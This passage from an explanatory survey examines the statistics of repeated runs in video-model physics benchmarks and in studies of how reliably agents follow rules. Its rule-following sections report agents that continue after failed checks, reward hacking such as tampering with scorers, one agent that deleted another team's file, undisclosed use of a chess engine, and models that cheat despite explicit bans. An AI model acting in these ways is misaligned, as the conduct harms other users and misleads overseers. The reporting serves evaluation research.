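This average reflects both wrong proportions and unreadable clips. No model produced more than three readable clips of the pendulum, so that scene alone added at least 0.10 to every model's average. Separately, the researchers assigned the unreadable clips in the four worst-affected scenes the outcomes that would most improve each model's score. Runway's score then fell from 0.48 to 0.08, which is still above the range for a perfect model. The conclusion that all six models are miscalibrated still holds, but the size of the error and the models' ranking depend heavily on how one treats unreadable clips.

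### Why 32 clips reveal only large errors

Some distance from the true proportions is normal, so *CaliBench* uses a chi-squared test to check whether chance could explain it. If O_i is the number of readable clips with outcome i and E_i is the number expected, the test statistic is

χ² = Σ_i (O_i − E_i)² / E_i.

In 32 rolls of a fair die, the expected count is 5.33 per face. Veo 3.1 produced the same face all 32 times. That face contributes (32 − 5.33)²/5.33, or 133.3, to the chi-squared statistic, and each of the other five contributes 5.33, for a total of 160. A fair die exceeds a value of about 11 only 5 percent of the time. The researchers then drew 50,000 sets of outcomes from the true probabilities and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as the model's.

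Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough readable clips to test. Running 44 tests would produce about two false alarms even if every model were perfectly calibrated, so the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple tests. After this correction, 28 of the 44 were significantly miscalibrated.

The test gives more weight to rare outcomes than the total variation distance does. On the roulette wheel, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 had almost the same distance, 0.12 and 0.11, but only Seedance's result was significant. Its ball landed in the green pocket in 4 of 27 readable clips, compared with an expected 0.7.

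The other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated, because 32 clips are too few to detect moderate errors reliably. The researchers calculated how large an error had to be for the test to detect it at least 80 percent of the time, assuming that the model favours a single outcome:

| Scene | Detectable distance, 32 clips | Detectable distance, 16 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Lottery | 0.22 | 0.31 |
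| Two equal outcomes | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Card or die | 0.26 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Galton board | 0.49 | 0.59 |

For two equally likely outcomes, a distance of 0.24 means a split of 74 to 26. For the die, 0.26 means one face comes up 43 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. A die loaded slightly less than that would often pass the test. HappyHorse's 15 balls on each side of the fork are also compatible with any true probability from about 0.31 to 0.69, based on the exact interval from the previous section.

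### Why models favour some outcomes

The starting picture can influence which outcome a model produces most often. In the dice picture, only the faces with one and five dots are visible. Of Seedance 2.0's clips, 56 percent showed a one and only 3 percent showed a two.

To test whether models could draw the missing faces, *CaliBench* asked for each face by name, with five seeds per request. Seedance produced the two-dot face in three of its five attempts, so it could draw that face but rarely did so without being asked. HappyHorse never produced a two, three, four or six, even on request, so its missing faces may reflect an inability to draw them as well as a bias. Five of the six models failed every request for a six, the face opposite the visible one-dot face.

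The strength of *guidance*, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the removal of noise, also matters. Cosmos 3 Super was the only one of the six models in which the researchers could change it. Lower guidance made the die fairer but left fewer clips readable. At the highest value tested, 9, the distance on the die was 0.51. At the two lowest values, 1 and 1.5, it was 0.17, about what chance would produce with so few readable clips, and the share of readable clips fell from 100 percent to 66 and 78 percent.

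Sadeghi argues in *Introducing CaliBench* (2026) that miscalibration matters most when engineers use video models to test robots or self-driving cars. A simulator that always shows the most likely outcome would hide the rare accidents that these tests are meant to find. Sadeghi works at Odyssey, which has a commercial interest in the question because it builds models for simulation, but a separate team has since reached similar results.

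### A larger test with eleven models

Pu and colleagues tested eleven models on 50 scenarios, with 50 clips per scenario. In half of the scenarios, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, the true probabilities are known. The models' average total variation distance from those probabilities ranged from 0.21 for Cosmos 3 Super to 0.43 for HappyHorse. In the other half, such as flipping a bottle, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they measured only the share of those outcomes that appeared. This share averaged between 42 and 72 percent, depending on the model.

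These averages leave out scenarios in which fewer than 20 of the 50 clips had a readable outcome. LTX-2.3 had the best coverage of possible outcomes, but only 24 percent of its scenarios with known probabilities had enough readable clips. No model combined accurate proportions, broad coverage and consistently readable clips.

Cosmos 3 Super had the most accurate proportions in this study but the second-worst overall score in *CaliBench*. It was also the closest to the true proportions on the die and at the junction in *CaliBench*, but the many unreadable clips it produced in other scenes lowered its overall score.

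Pu and colleagues also varied the number of clips from 1 to 100. With more clips, more of the possible outcomes appeared, but the distance from the true proportions stayed largely the same. Small samples therefore don't explain most of the error, and running the same model more often would not remove it.

Another experiment tested whether changing a scene changed the proportions of outcomes correctly. Tilting a pencil that is about to fall should change the odds of where it lands, but the models' proportions moved too little or in the wrong direction. Adding irrelevant text to a Galton board shifted where the balls landed, though it should have had no effect.

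Language models have similar trouble with random choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.5 spread its answers fairly evenly when asked in English but always gave the same answer when asked in Chinese. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), repeated requests for six numbers from 1 to 49 produced some tickets more often than a fair draw would. The answers still varied, so variation between runs does not show that the proportions are right. The study could not rule out that the provider was reusing stored answers, which would also make some tickets more common.

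### When the seed sets the physics

*PhysWeep*, published in September 2026, used repeated runs to test whether video models respond to a request for a particular physical value. It covered three open models (LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter) and six quantities: gravity, the frequency and damping of a pendulum, the bounciness of a ball, the stiffness of a spring, and friction on a slope.

Each model received a picture of a simple scene and a prompt describing the physics, such as motion on the Moon or on Jupiter. Software then tracked the object and calculated the value from its path. For a thrown ball, gravity contributes −½gt² to the height after time t, so fitting a parabola to the path gives g. The researchers rejected clips whose motion fitted the law poorly. On simulated videos with known values, the same software recovered them almost exactly.

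CogVideoX produced smooth, believable falls with the wrong gravity. With one seed, the measured gravity was about 11.4 metres per second squared, whether the request was for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another seed, it was about 7.1. A user who asked for 7 and got the second seed would have concluded that the model had followed the request. The error shows up only when the same seed is used with other requests.

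Averaging over seeds also hides the problem. The average of 11.4 and 7.1 is 9.25, which is close to Earth's gravity, although neither seed produced that value. The average would be equally flat across requests if the model produced random values around 9.25 with no connection to the seed.

*PhysWeep* separates these two cases with the *Seed Determination Index*, which estimates how much of the variation in the measured value comes from differences between seeds:

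SDI = (MS_b − MS_w) / (MS_b + (n₀ − 1) MS_w).

Here n₀ is the average number of usable clips per seed. MS_w measures the variation among clips with the same seed. MS_b measures the variation between seed averages, scaled so that it would roughly equal MS_w if the seed had no effect.

If each of the two CogVideoX seeds has five clips, the reported spreads of 0.03 around 11.4 and 0.2 around 7.1 give an MS_w of about 0.02 and an MS_b of about 46. The index is then 0.998, so nearly all the variation comes from the seed. If the model had followed the requests, gravity would have varied widely within each seed while the seed averages stayed close together, and the index would have been 0. It would also be close to 0 for random values unrelated to the seed.

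This calculation requires running every requested value with every seed. If each request had its own seed, a model that ignored the request could appear to follow it perfectly because the seeds happened to give the right values.

Eight combinations of model and quantity had enough usable clips for a full analysis:

| Model | Thrown ball (gravity) | Bouncing ball (bounciness) | Slope (friction) |
|---|---|---|---|
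| LTX-Video | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.511 |
| CogVideoX | 0.919 | 0.997 | – |
| DynamiCrafter | 0.343 | 0.997 | 0.176 |

According to *PhysWeep*, five of the eight index values clearly support a seed effect. The evidence is strongest for CogVideoX. DynamiCrafter also produced clear motion with wrong values, but its index is high only for the bouncing ball. LTX-Video mostly left the thrown ball near its starting position, so its high index for gravity reflects differences between clips in which the ball barely fell.

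The index measures the share of the variation that the seed explains, not how much variation there is. CogVideoX's bouncing balls had an index of 0.997, but they all kept between 97 and 100 percent of their speed at each bounce, whatever the prompt requested. The seed explained nearly all of this very small variation. The larger error was the same for every seed, which makes it a systematic violation of the request.

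Another weakness of the design is that the seed set both the object's starting conditions and the model's random noise, so the two effects are mixed. Some of the apparent effect of the noise may come from small differences in the starting picture.

The results also cover only three models, all older and open, and simple scenes of a single disc on a plain background, unlike most of the video that such models learn from. DynamiCrafter's clips were only 16 frames long, too short to show a full swing of the pendulum or spring. By the study's count, only 152 of 1,070 clips had motion that the software could use, so the findings describe only what these models do when they produce measurable motion.

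Newer models also often fail to respond to a change in the scene, though it is unclear whether the seed plays the same role in them. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave eleven video models pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a ball that gets stuck in one and rolls through in the other. In that example, nine models showed the same outcome for both pictures. Either clip might have passed as correct by itself, so the mistake was visible only when the two were compared. On the simulated pairs, the average success rate on the easiest task was 13.3 percent.

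### How much real experiments vary

Real experiments also come out slightly differently each time, so a generated clip can't be expected to match a recording exactly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to set the maximum score. The benchmark is a revision of an earlier one, Physics-IQ, and contains 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes. Each experiment was filmed twice from three angles for the original benchmark.

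The model receives a prompt and the start of the first recording, usually as a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. Software compares the generated video with what happened in that recording. Three of the four measures compare movement: where it happens, where and when it happens, and where and how much of it happens. Each of these three is an overlap. For location, the overlap is the area that moves in both videos divided by the area that moves in either. The fourth is the difference in pixel values.

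The second recording of the same experiment is compared with the first in the same way as a generated clip. If the two recordings overlap by 0.6, that is the best a model can reasonably achieve, and a generated clip with an overlap of 0.3 scores 50 percent. In the original data, the areas of movement in two real recordings overlapped by only about 66 percent on average, and by about 53 percent when the movement also had to happen at the same moment. Without this adjustment, even a perfect simulator would lose nearly half the marks on the comparison that includes timing.

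The original benchmark divided the models' average overlap by the average overlap between real recordings. This marks models down on experiments whose recordings vary a lot. Suppose two recordings overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and by 0.5 in another, for an average of 0.7. A model that did as well as a second recording would score 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, on the first experiment and 0.71 on the second. The revised version compares each clip with the limit for its own experiment and caps each measure at 1, so the model would get full marks on both.

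In the revised scoring, with improved prompts and cleaned-up recordings, the six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100, with Grok Imagine Video the highest. All six scored far below a second real recording.

Two recordings give only a rough idea of how much an experiment varies, and each generated clip is still compared with only one of them. The score can't show whether a model's clips differ from each other as much as real recordings do. A model that always produced the same typical outcome could score well here and still fail a test of proportions like *CaliBench*.

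Rädsch and colleagues ran each model four times on the whole benchmark, which also helped them spot a change in a hosted model. Sora 2 averaged 15.7 on the original prompts in April 2026, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs. A single run from October 2025 had scored 40.6. The difference of nearly 25 points is far too large to be ordinary run-to-run variation, which suggests that the hosted system had changed.

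## How consistently do language models and agents keep to stated rules?

Language models and agents usually make the same decision each time they face the same written rule. In the studies that repeated their tests, between about 3 and 28 percent of decisions changed from run to run, depending on the system, the temperature and the number of runs. Consistent decisions can still be wrong. In one large test, agents that should have stopped when a check failed mostly carried on, and on some tasks nearly all of them did.

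This section covers written rules, such as a company's contract policy, a ban on cheating or an instruction to stop under certain conditions. The compliance rate can depend heavily on how strictly the judge reads the rule.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests. The 876 requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to every request twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from another company, labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer with caveats or a full answer. The rule in this test is to refuse, so a full answer breaks it.

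A prompt *flips* if its runs do not all receive the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped, first among the five runs at each temperature and then among all twenty:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
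| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Between 72 and 82 percent of prompts got the same label in all twenty runs. Many of the others got a different label in only a few runs. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs share a label. By that standard, only 6.7 to 12.0 percent of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

Part of the difference between the last column and the others comes from the number of runs. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise gives a full answer, the chance that n runs do not all agree is

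1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.9, the expected flip rate is 41 percent with five runs and 88 percent with twenty, even though the model is the same. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

At temperature zero, small rounding differences still change the text, as they did in the Feynman experiment. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6 percent of prompts, compared with 73.4 percent for Llama. But only 9.2 percent of Qwen's prompts flipped, so most of the changes in wording did not change the decision. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

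Flips were most common where the rule is unclear. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3 percent of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text were unstable. On average, the most common label covered 57 percent of their runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, and the most common label covered 99 percent of their runs. A model may have no settled answer on whether reproducing a song lyric is harmful, while safety training probably gives it clear guidance on self-harm.

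The flip rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. Averaged over the four models, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped with three labels. This fell to 17.8 percent when partial answers were counted as full answers, and to 11.4 percent when they were counted as refusals, which is the lenient reading of the rule. Even under that reading, about one prompt in nine sometimes got a full answer and sometimes a partial answer or refusal.

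### How often one run matches the usual decision

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a run drawn at random from the five at a given temperature has the most common label among those five. A larger Llama model was the judge. Agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1.0.

On a set of 876 prompts, a single run gives a label that differs from the usual one on about 11 prompts at 98.7 percent agreement and about 85 at 90.3 percent. This may not matter to a developer who wants the overall refusal rate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a list of which requests the model refuses would be noticeably unreliable at the higher temperature.

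These agreement figures are somewhat too high, because the single run is one of the five that determine the majority. If a model refuses at random half the time, one of its five runs will match their majority 69 percent of the time on average, but a fresh sixth run would match it only 50 percent of the time. The overlap makes little difference on most prompts, because the model nearly always behaves the same way on them, so agreement for a fresh run would probably not be far below Larsen's figures.

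The high share of stable prompts also reflects the choice of prompts. Most of the requests in these two sets are plainly harmful, and the models refuse them in nearly every run. A set with more borderline requests would produce more flips from the same models. The results cover only direct requests, and only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. We can't infer the flip rate of a current large model from these results.

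### Contract review at temperature zero

A model can also check whether someone else's document follows a rule. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested this in *PolicyGuard* with confidentiality agreements at the technology company Fujitsu. They paired five contracts with 95 guidelines from an internal company playbook, which gave 475 decisions on whether a contract complied with a guideline. Each system made every decision ten times at temperature zero, and a run succeeded if its decision matched the answer verified by the company's legal team.

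The simplest system gave the language model GPT-4.1 the guideline and the contract and asked for a verdict. PolicyGuard, which Malik and colleagues built, first turns each guideline into a logical rule, for example that a contract breaks policy if it requires written confirmation of oral disclosures and allows more than ten days for it. GPT-4.1 then answers true-or-false questions about the contract, such as whether the deadline is ten days or less. An ordinary logic program applies the rule to those answers to produce the verdict.

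| System | Average accuracy of one run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the original policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy and a sharper version of the rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The second column is pass^10, the probability that all ten runs succeed. In 97.0 percent of cases, PolicyGuard made the same decision in all ten runs. That figure describes the combined system, whose final step is deterministic, so it does not measure the consistency of GPT-4.1 alone at temperature zero.

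With the original policy, GPT-4.1 averaged 76.1 percent accuracy, but only 69.1 percent of its decisions were right in every run. The 7.0-point gap between the two columns must come from decisions that were right in some runs and wrong in others, so at least 7 percent of decisions flipped. The true share could be as high as 31 percent. A sharper rule made the model more accurate but narrowed the gap only slightly, to 5.1 points.

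If 97.0 percent of PolicyGuard's decisions never changed across ten runs and 92.1 percent were always right, then 4.9 percent were always wrong. The average error rate was 6.6 percent, so roughly three-quarters of the errors were systematic, and running PolicyGuard again would not reveal them.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A program that declared every contract compliant would always give the same answer and would score 86.5 percent on these contracts, well above GPT-4.1 with the original policy, but it would miss every breach. Malik and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score for breaches, which combines the share of breaches found with the share of flagged breaches that were real. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, and the best of four prompting methods scored 42.9.

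### Proceeding, diverting and stopping

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 97 quality-control tasks from manufacturing to test whether agents apply rules to their own results, as a long analysis requires. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving industrial processes. Each stage has conditions that must hold before the next one makes sense.

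For example, an engineer studying variation in a product first has to check the measuring instrument. One of the benchmark's rules lets the analysis continue only if the instrument accounts for at most 30 percent of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories. If the check fails, an agent may have to collect other data, switch to a different analysis or stop.

Peng and colleagues made different versions of the data for the same point in a task, to separate good judgement from a habit of always continuing or always stopping. The agent should continue in one version, where the check passes, and divert or stop in another, where it fails. Software reads the record of the agent's actions, and any forbidden calculation counts as a violation, even if the final report leaves out the result.

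Thirteen agents attempted each task three times. On first attempts, they chose correctly in 92 percent of the cases where they should have continued (95 percent interval, 86 to 97 percent) and in 19 percent of those where they should have stopped (8 to 30 percent). When a check had failed, no agent chose correctly more than 25 percent of the time. The agents' average scores on the whole benchmark ranged from 0.379 to 0.662, but those with higher scores were almost no better at stopping.

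Many of these errors followed a correct check. In 272 decisions where the agent should not have continued, it had reported the check's result and the software had confirmed the value. The agent still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed check appears in the record before the forbidden analysis, so the agent already had the result when it continued.

The repeated attempts suggest that most failures were consistent rather than bad luck. Depending on the agent, 23 to 37 percent of tasks succeeded at least once in three attempts, and 10 to 29 percent succeeded all three times. Even the agent that solved the most tasks at least once failed 63 percent of them on every attempt. Any one agent had mixed results on at most 27 percent of tasks, which is the difference between the highest figure for at least one success and the lowest for three.

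Diverting was the hardest. In 18 tasks, a control chart shows that a manufacturing process is unstable, and the agent has to find the cause before calculating *capability indices*, which compare the spread of a process with its permitted limits and mean little when the process is unstable. Agents calculated the indices anyway in 216 of 234 first attempts and completed the correct alternative route in only 6. Eleven of the thirteen agents had no task in this group on which all three attempts succeeded, and the best agent had two.

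The agents sometimes erred by going back rather than forward. Two of the decision points concern a trial that tests whether an improvement worked. The agent should finish if it did and return to an earlier analysis if it didn't. The agents correctly went back after 25 of the 26 failed trials, but they also went back after 23 of the 39 successful ones. A tendency to run every available analysis would explain this better than a simple reluctance to stop.

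The compliance rate is much higher under a more lenient standard. Certified quality experts reviewed the reports for a sample of 60 decisions by eleven of the agents. For 32 of these decisions, the software had flagged a forbidden route after a failed check. In 17 of the 32, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or a recommendation the evidence did not support. In the other 15, the report left out the invalid result or used a substitute the experts accepted. When Peng and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all such decisions, the agents' accuracy after a failed check was 17 percent by the software's standard and 50 percent by the experts'. An engineer who reads only the report would care about the second figure, which still means that half the decisions were wrong.

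### Cheating rates and the runs behind them

Agents may also break a rule to finish a task. The AI security company Gray Swan measures this with a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get credit without doing the job properly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect among the forms of cheating. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

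| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios are spread over 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. Some rates, such as 4.1 and 62.8 percent, are not multiples of 0.8, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The total number of runs per model is therefore uncertain.

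The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent or similar) runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but with intervals this wide, models a few points apart may not really differ.

As with the physics scores, the average hides differences between scenarios. The 25 rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash add up to 15.7, and no single rate can exceed 1, so the model cheated at least once in at least 16 scenarios. It could have cheated nearly every time in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine, or about 63 percent of the time in all 25. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates add up to only 0.2. The model might cheat one time in five in a single scenario, or much less often in several. In the first case, someone deploying it on a task like that scenario would face a risk 25 times the published average.

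### When the wording changes the decision

A model can make the same decision in every run even when that decision depends on a few words of the prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play a chess game presented as a test of "your ability", in an environment that also contained Stockfish, a powerful chess program. The model used the program in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed its use of Stockfish in its final output.

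Hoang then linked the phrase to a short definition saying that the moves must come from the model's own thinking. In five new runs, the model read the definition first and never used Stockfish. The exact interval for the rate of engine use is 0.83 to 1 in the first 20 runs and 0 to 0.52 in the new ones, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference even with only five new runs. Hoang argues that "your ability" could reasonably include the tools available, in which case the model broke no rule it had been given in the first 20 runs. Whether its behaviour counts as cheating therefore depends on how the prompt is interpreted, which repeated runs can't determine.

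Explicit prohibitions do not always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. One prompt had no special warning, another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt.

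The 1,518 records in this experiment amount to one run for each combination of model, task and prompt. That is enough to show a large average effect across 22 models, but it is weak evidence about any one model, because a single extra case of cheating moves a model's rate by more than 4 points. Kouremetis reports that stricter prompts increased cheating in four models, and some of those increases could be run-to-run variation.

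Peng and colleagues used repeated attempts to test the effect of wording. A revised prompt told the agents that stopping when justified counts as completing the task and that continuing invalidly earns no credit. On first attempts, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82 to 67 percent. The other twelve agents stayed below 50 percent after failed checks.

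In a follow-up with three attempts per task, a paraphrase of the permission improved GPT-6 Astra's results by a similar amount, which suggests that the effect did not depend on the exact wording. The permission had little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose accuracy after failed checks was 19 percent. Stating the rules raised that to 44 percent with almost no loss elsewhere. The same statement lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 42 points in cases where it should have continued, and any gain in stopping was uncertain.

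Results were much better on a smaller set of genetics tasks. With a prompt that set out the protocol, three OpenAI models made the right choice in 62 of 72 decisions where a check had failed. The subject, the prompt and the access controls all differed from those in the factory tasks, so the improvement has no single clear cause. One comparison kept the subject fixed, using a check on population structure in genetic data. The models chose correctly in 4 of 6 first attempts when the prompt explained the consequences of failure, and in none of 6 when it gave only the numerical thresholds.

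## How far can a score from one sample per prompt be trusted?

A single-sample score is a reasonable estimate of a model's average compliance over many prompts. With 300 prompts, it usually falls within six percentage points of that average. But it is very weak evidence about any one prompt and doesn't measure how consistent the model is. Two models can get the same score even if one breaks the rule at random and the other always breaks it on the same prompts.

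### What the score estimates

Suppose a benchmark's M prompts are drawn at random from a large pool of similar prompts. Prompt i has compliance probability p_i, and the average probability over the whole pool is p̄. The single-sample score S is the average of the M results X_i, where X_i is 1 if the output for prompt i complied and 0 otherwise.

Each X_i depends on two random draws, the prompt from the pool and the seed. Over both draws, the probability that X_i = 1 is p̄, so the expected value of S is also p̄. The score is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of mean compliance.

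A variable that equals 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise has variance p̄(1 − p̄). If the results on different prompts are independent, the variance of their average is

Var(S) = p̄(1 − p̄) / M.

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and p̄. If p̄ is 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2.5 points with 400. About 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of p̄.

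The formula contains p̄ but not the spread of the individual probabilities around it. The law of total variance shows why the spread drops out. It splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E means the average over the pool of prompts. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the sampling variance, which comes from differences between runs on the same prompt. Var(p) is the prompt variance, which comes from differences in p between prompts. Written out in full, the right-hand side is p̄ − E[p²] + E[p²] − p̄², and the E[p²] terms cancel. For a given p̄, a model with more sampling variance must therefore have less prompt variance, and the total stays the same.

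### Two models that both average 50 percent

Model A complies with probability 0.5 on each of 100 prompts. Model B always complies on 50 of them and never on the other 50. Model C complies with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest. All three comply 50 percent of the time on average.

| Model | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Standard error, new prompts | Standard error, same prompts again |
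|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 5 points | 0 points |
| C | 0.09 | 0.16 | 5 points | 3 points |

If someone reruns the same 100 prompts, model A's score will usually land between 40 and 60, while model B's will be exactly 50 every time. With 100 new prompts from the same kind of pool, both scores will move by about 5 points. Model B's score moves because the new set may contain more or fewer of the prompts it always passes.

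If half the prompts in B's pool are certain passes and half are certain failures, the result on a randomly drawn prompt is a pass with probability 0.5, as it is for A. The two models therefore produce the same distribution of passes and failures, and no statistical test can separate them using one run per prompt. Someone who knew in advance which kinds of prompt were difficult might be able to tell them apart, but the score alone doesn't contain that information.

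A second run separates them, because model A gets a different result on about 50 of the 100 prompts and model B on none. For two runs, the flip formula from the previous section reduces to 2p(1 − p), which is twice the sampling variance, so halving the share of prompts whose result changes gives an estimate of that variance. Two runs are still far too few to estimate p for any one prompt.

The difference between A and B affects anyone who uses the list of failures. Model A fails about 50 prompts on the first run, and about 25 of those would pass on a second run with no change to the model. A developer who adjusts the model and retests only the failures could mistake those 25 passes for improvements. Retesting all 100 prompts avoids the problem, because about 25 of the prompts that passed before will now fail, offsetting the new passes. With model B, any failure that turns into a pass reflects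 a real change in the model.

The models also differ in how many prompts they pass on both of two runs, about 25 for A and 50 for B. This count is an example of pass^k, which the next section covers.

### Why resampling the prompts covers both kinds of variance

Researchers often calculate the uncertainty of a score with the *bootstrap*. A program draws M results at random from the original M, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score of the new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting scores form the interval.

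*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* applies this to its 268 ordinary prompts, with 2,000 resamples. These are the shares of clips that passed every physical statement, for five of the seven models:

| Model | Passed | 95% interval | Standard deviation over resamples | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 66.0% | 60.1 to 71.6% | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |
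| Kling 3.0 Omni | 34.3% | 28.7 to 39.9% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Veo 3.1 | 21.6% | 17.2 to 26.9% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| LTX-2.3 | 9.7% | 6.3 to 13.4% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| JavisDiT++ | 0% | 0 to 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

The last column uses p̄(1 − p̄)/M with the observed score in place of p̄, and it agrees with the resampling to within rounding. These intervals include run-to-run variation even though each prompt was run only once. Each pass or failure depends on both the prompt and the seed, so the scatter among the 268 results reflects both sources of variance. Adding a separate allowance for the seed would count its variance twice.

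The intervals show how much the score might have varied with other prompts of the same kind and other seeds. Rerunning the same 268 prompts should change the score less. For Veo 3.1, the standard deviation between reruns could be anything from zero, if the same prompts fail every time, to 2.5 points, if every prompt has the same chance of failing.

The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, drawing on textbooks, classroom demonstrations and everyday observations, and balanced them across categories. The interval therefore applies only to prompts that they might have written in the same way, and not to users' actual requests, which could be easier or harder.

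The bootstrap also fails when every result is the same. JavisDiT++ passed none of the 268 prompts, so every resample scored zero and the interval has no width. The exact method used earlier for single prompts gives an upper limit of 1.4 percent on the pass rate.

Scores for parts of a benchmark are less precise because they are based on fewer prompts. Only 36 of the 268 prompts involve a change in the surroundings, such as closing a ringing alarm clock in a padded box. Seedance 2.0 passed 72.2 percent of these, with a standard error of 7.5 points, and 73.2 percent of the 127 prompts in which the scene stays the same. With only 36 prompts in one category, a real difference of ten points between the two could easily go unnoticed.

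Small changes in a score are hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers took 195 of the prompts, removed the words that state the physical outcome, and generated new clips with Seedance 2.0. The pass rate fell from 62.6 to 59.5 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.49). The new clips differ from the old ones in both prompt wording and random draw. With one clip per version, there is no way to know how much each contributed to the three-point fall, or whether chance partly cancelled a real effect of the wording.

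### Pairs of prompts that need opposite endings

Single-sample results can be more informative when a benchmark links its prompts. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does this in *WorldState-Bench*, which tests whether a video model follows a rule that depends on something the picture doesn't show. For example, a locked chest in a game should open only if the player has the key, even though the chest looks the same either way.

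The benchmark has 50 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same first frame, action and rule, but different hidden values, so they need different endings. In one pair, the hidden value determines whether a curtain opens or a sign glows red. The prompt includes the rule, the hidden value and the action, which is all the model needs to choose the right ending. An image generator drew the first frames, and a language model that can read images checked them repeatedly for clues to the hidden value.

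Each of eleven video models generated 100 clips, one per case. A Qwen vision model judged each clip from three frames per second plus the final frame. It classified the ending as the one the case required, the one required by the other case in its pair, or unclear. On a sample of 102 clips, it agreed with the majority of human raters on 91 percent.

MiniMax-H3 showed the right ending in 66 of its 100 clips, the best result among the eleven. Both clips were right in 16 of the 50 pairs. These two numbers are enough to work out what happened in the rest. Let a be the number of pairs with two correct clips, b the number with exactly one, and c the number with none. Then

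a + b + c = 50 and 2a + b = 66.

Since a = 16, b = 66 − 32 = 34 and c = 0, so each of the other 34 pairs had exactly one correct clip.

The judge marked none of MiniMax-H3's clips as unclear, so each wrong clip showed the ending that belonged to the other case. The model therefore showed the same ending for both hidden values in all 34 pairs, which was right for one value and wrong for the other.

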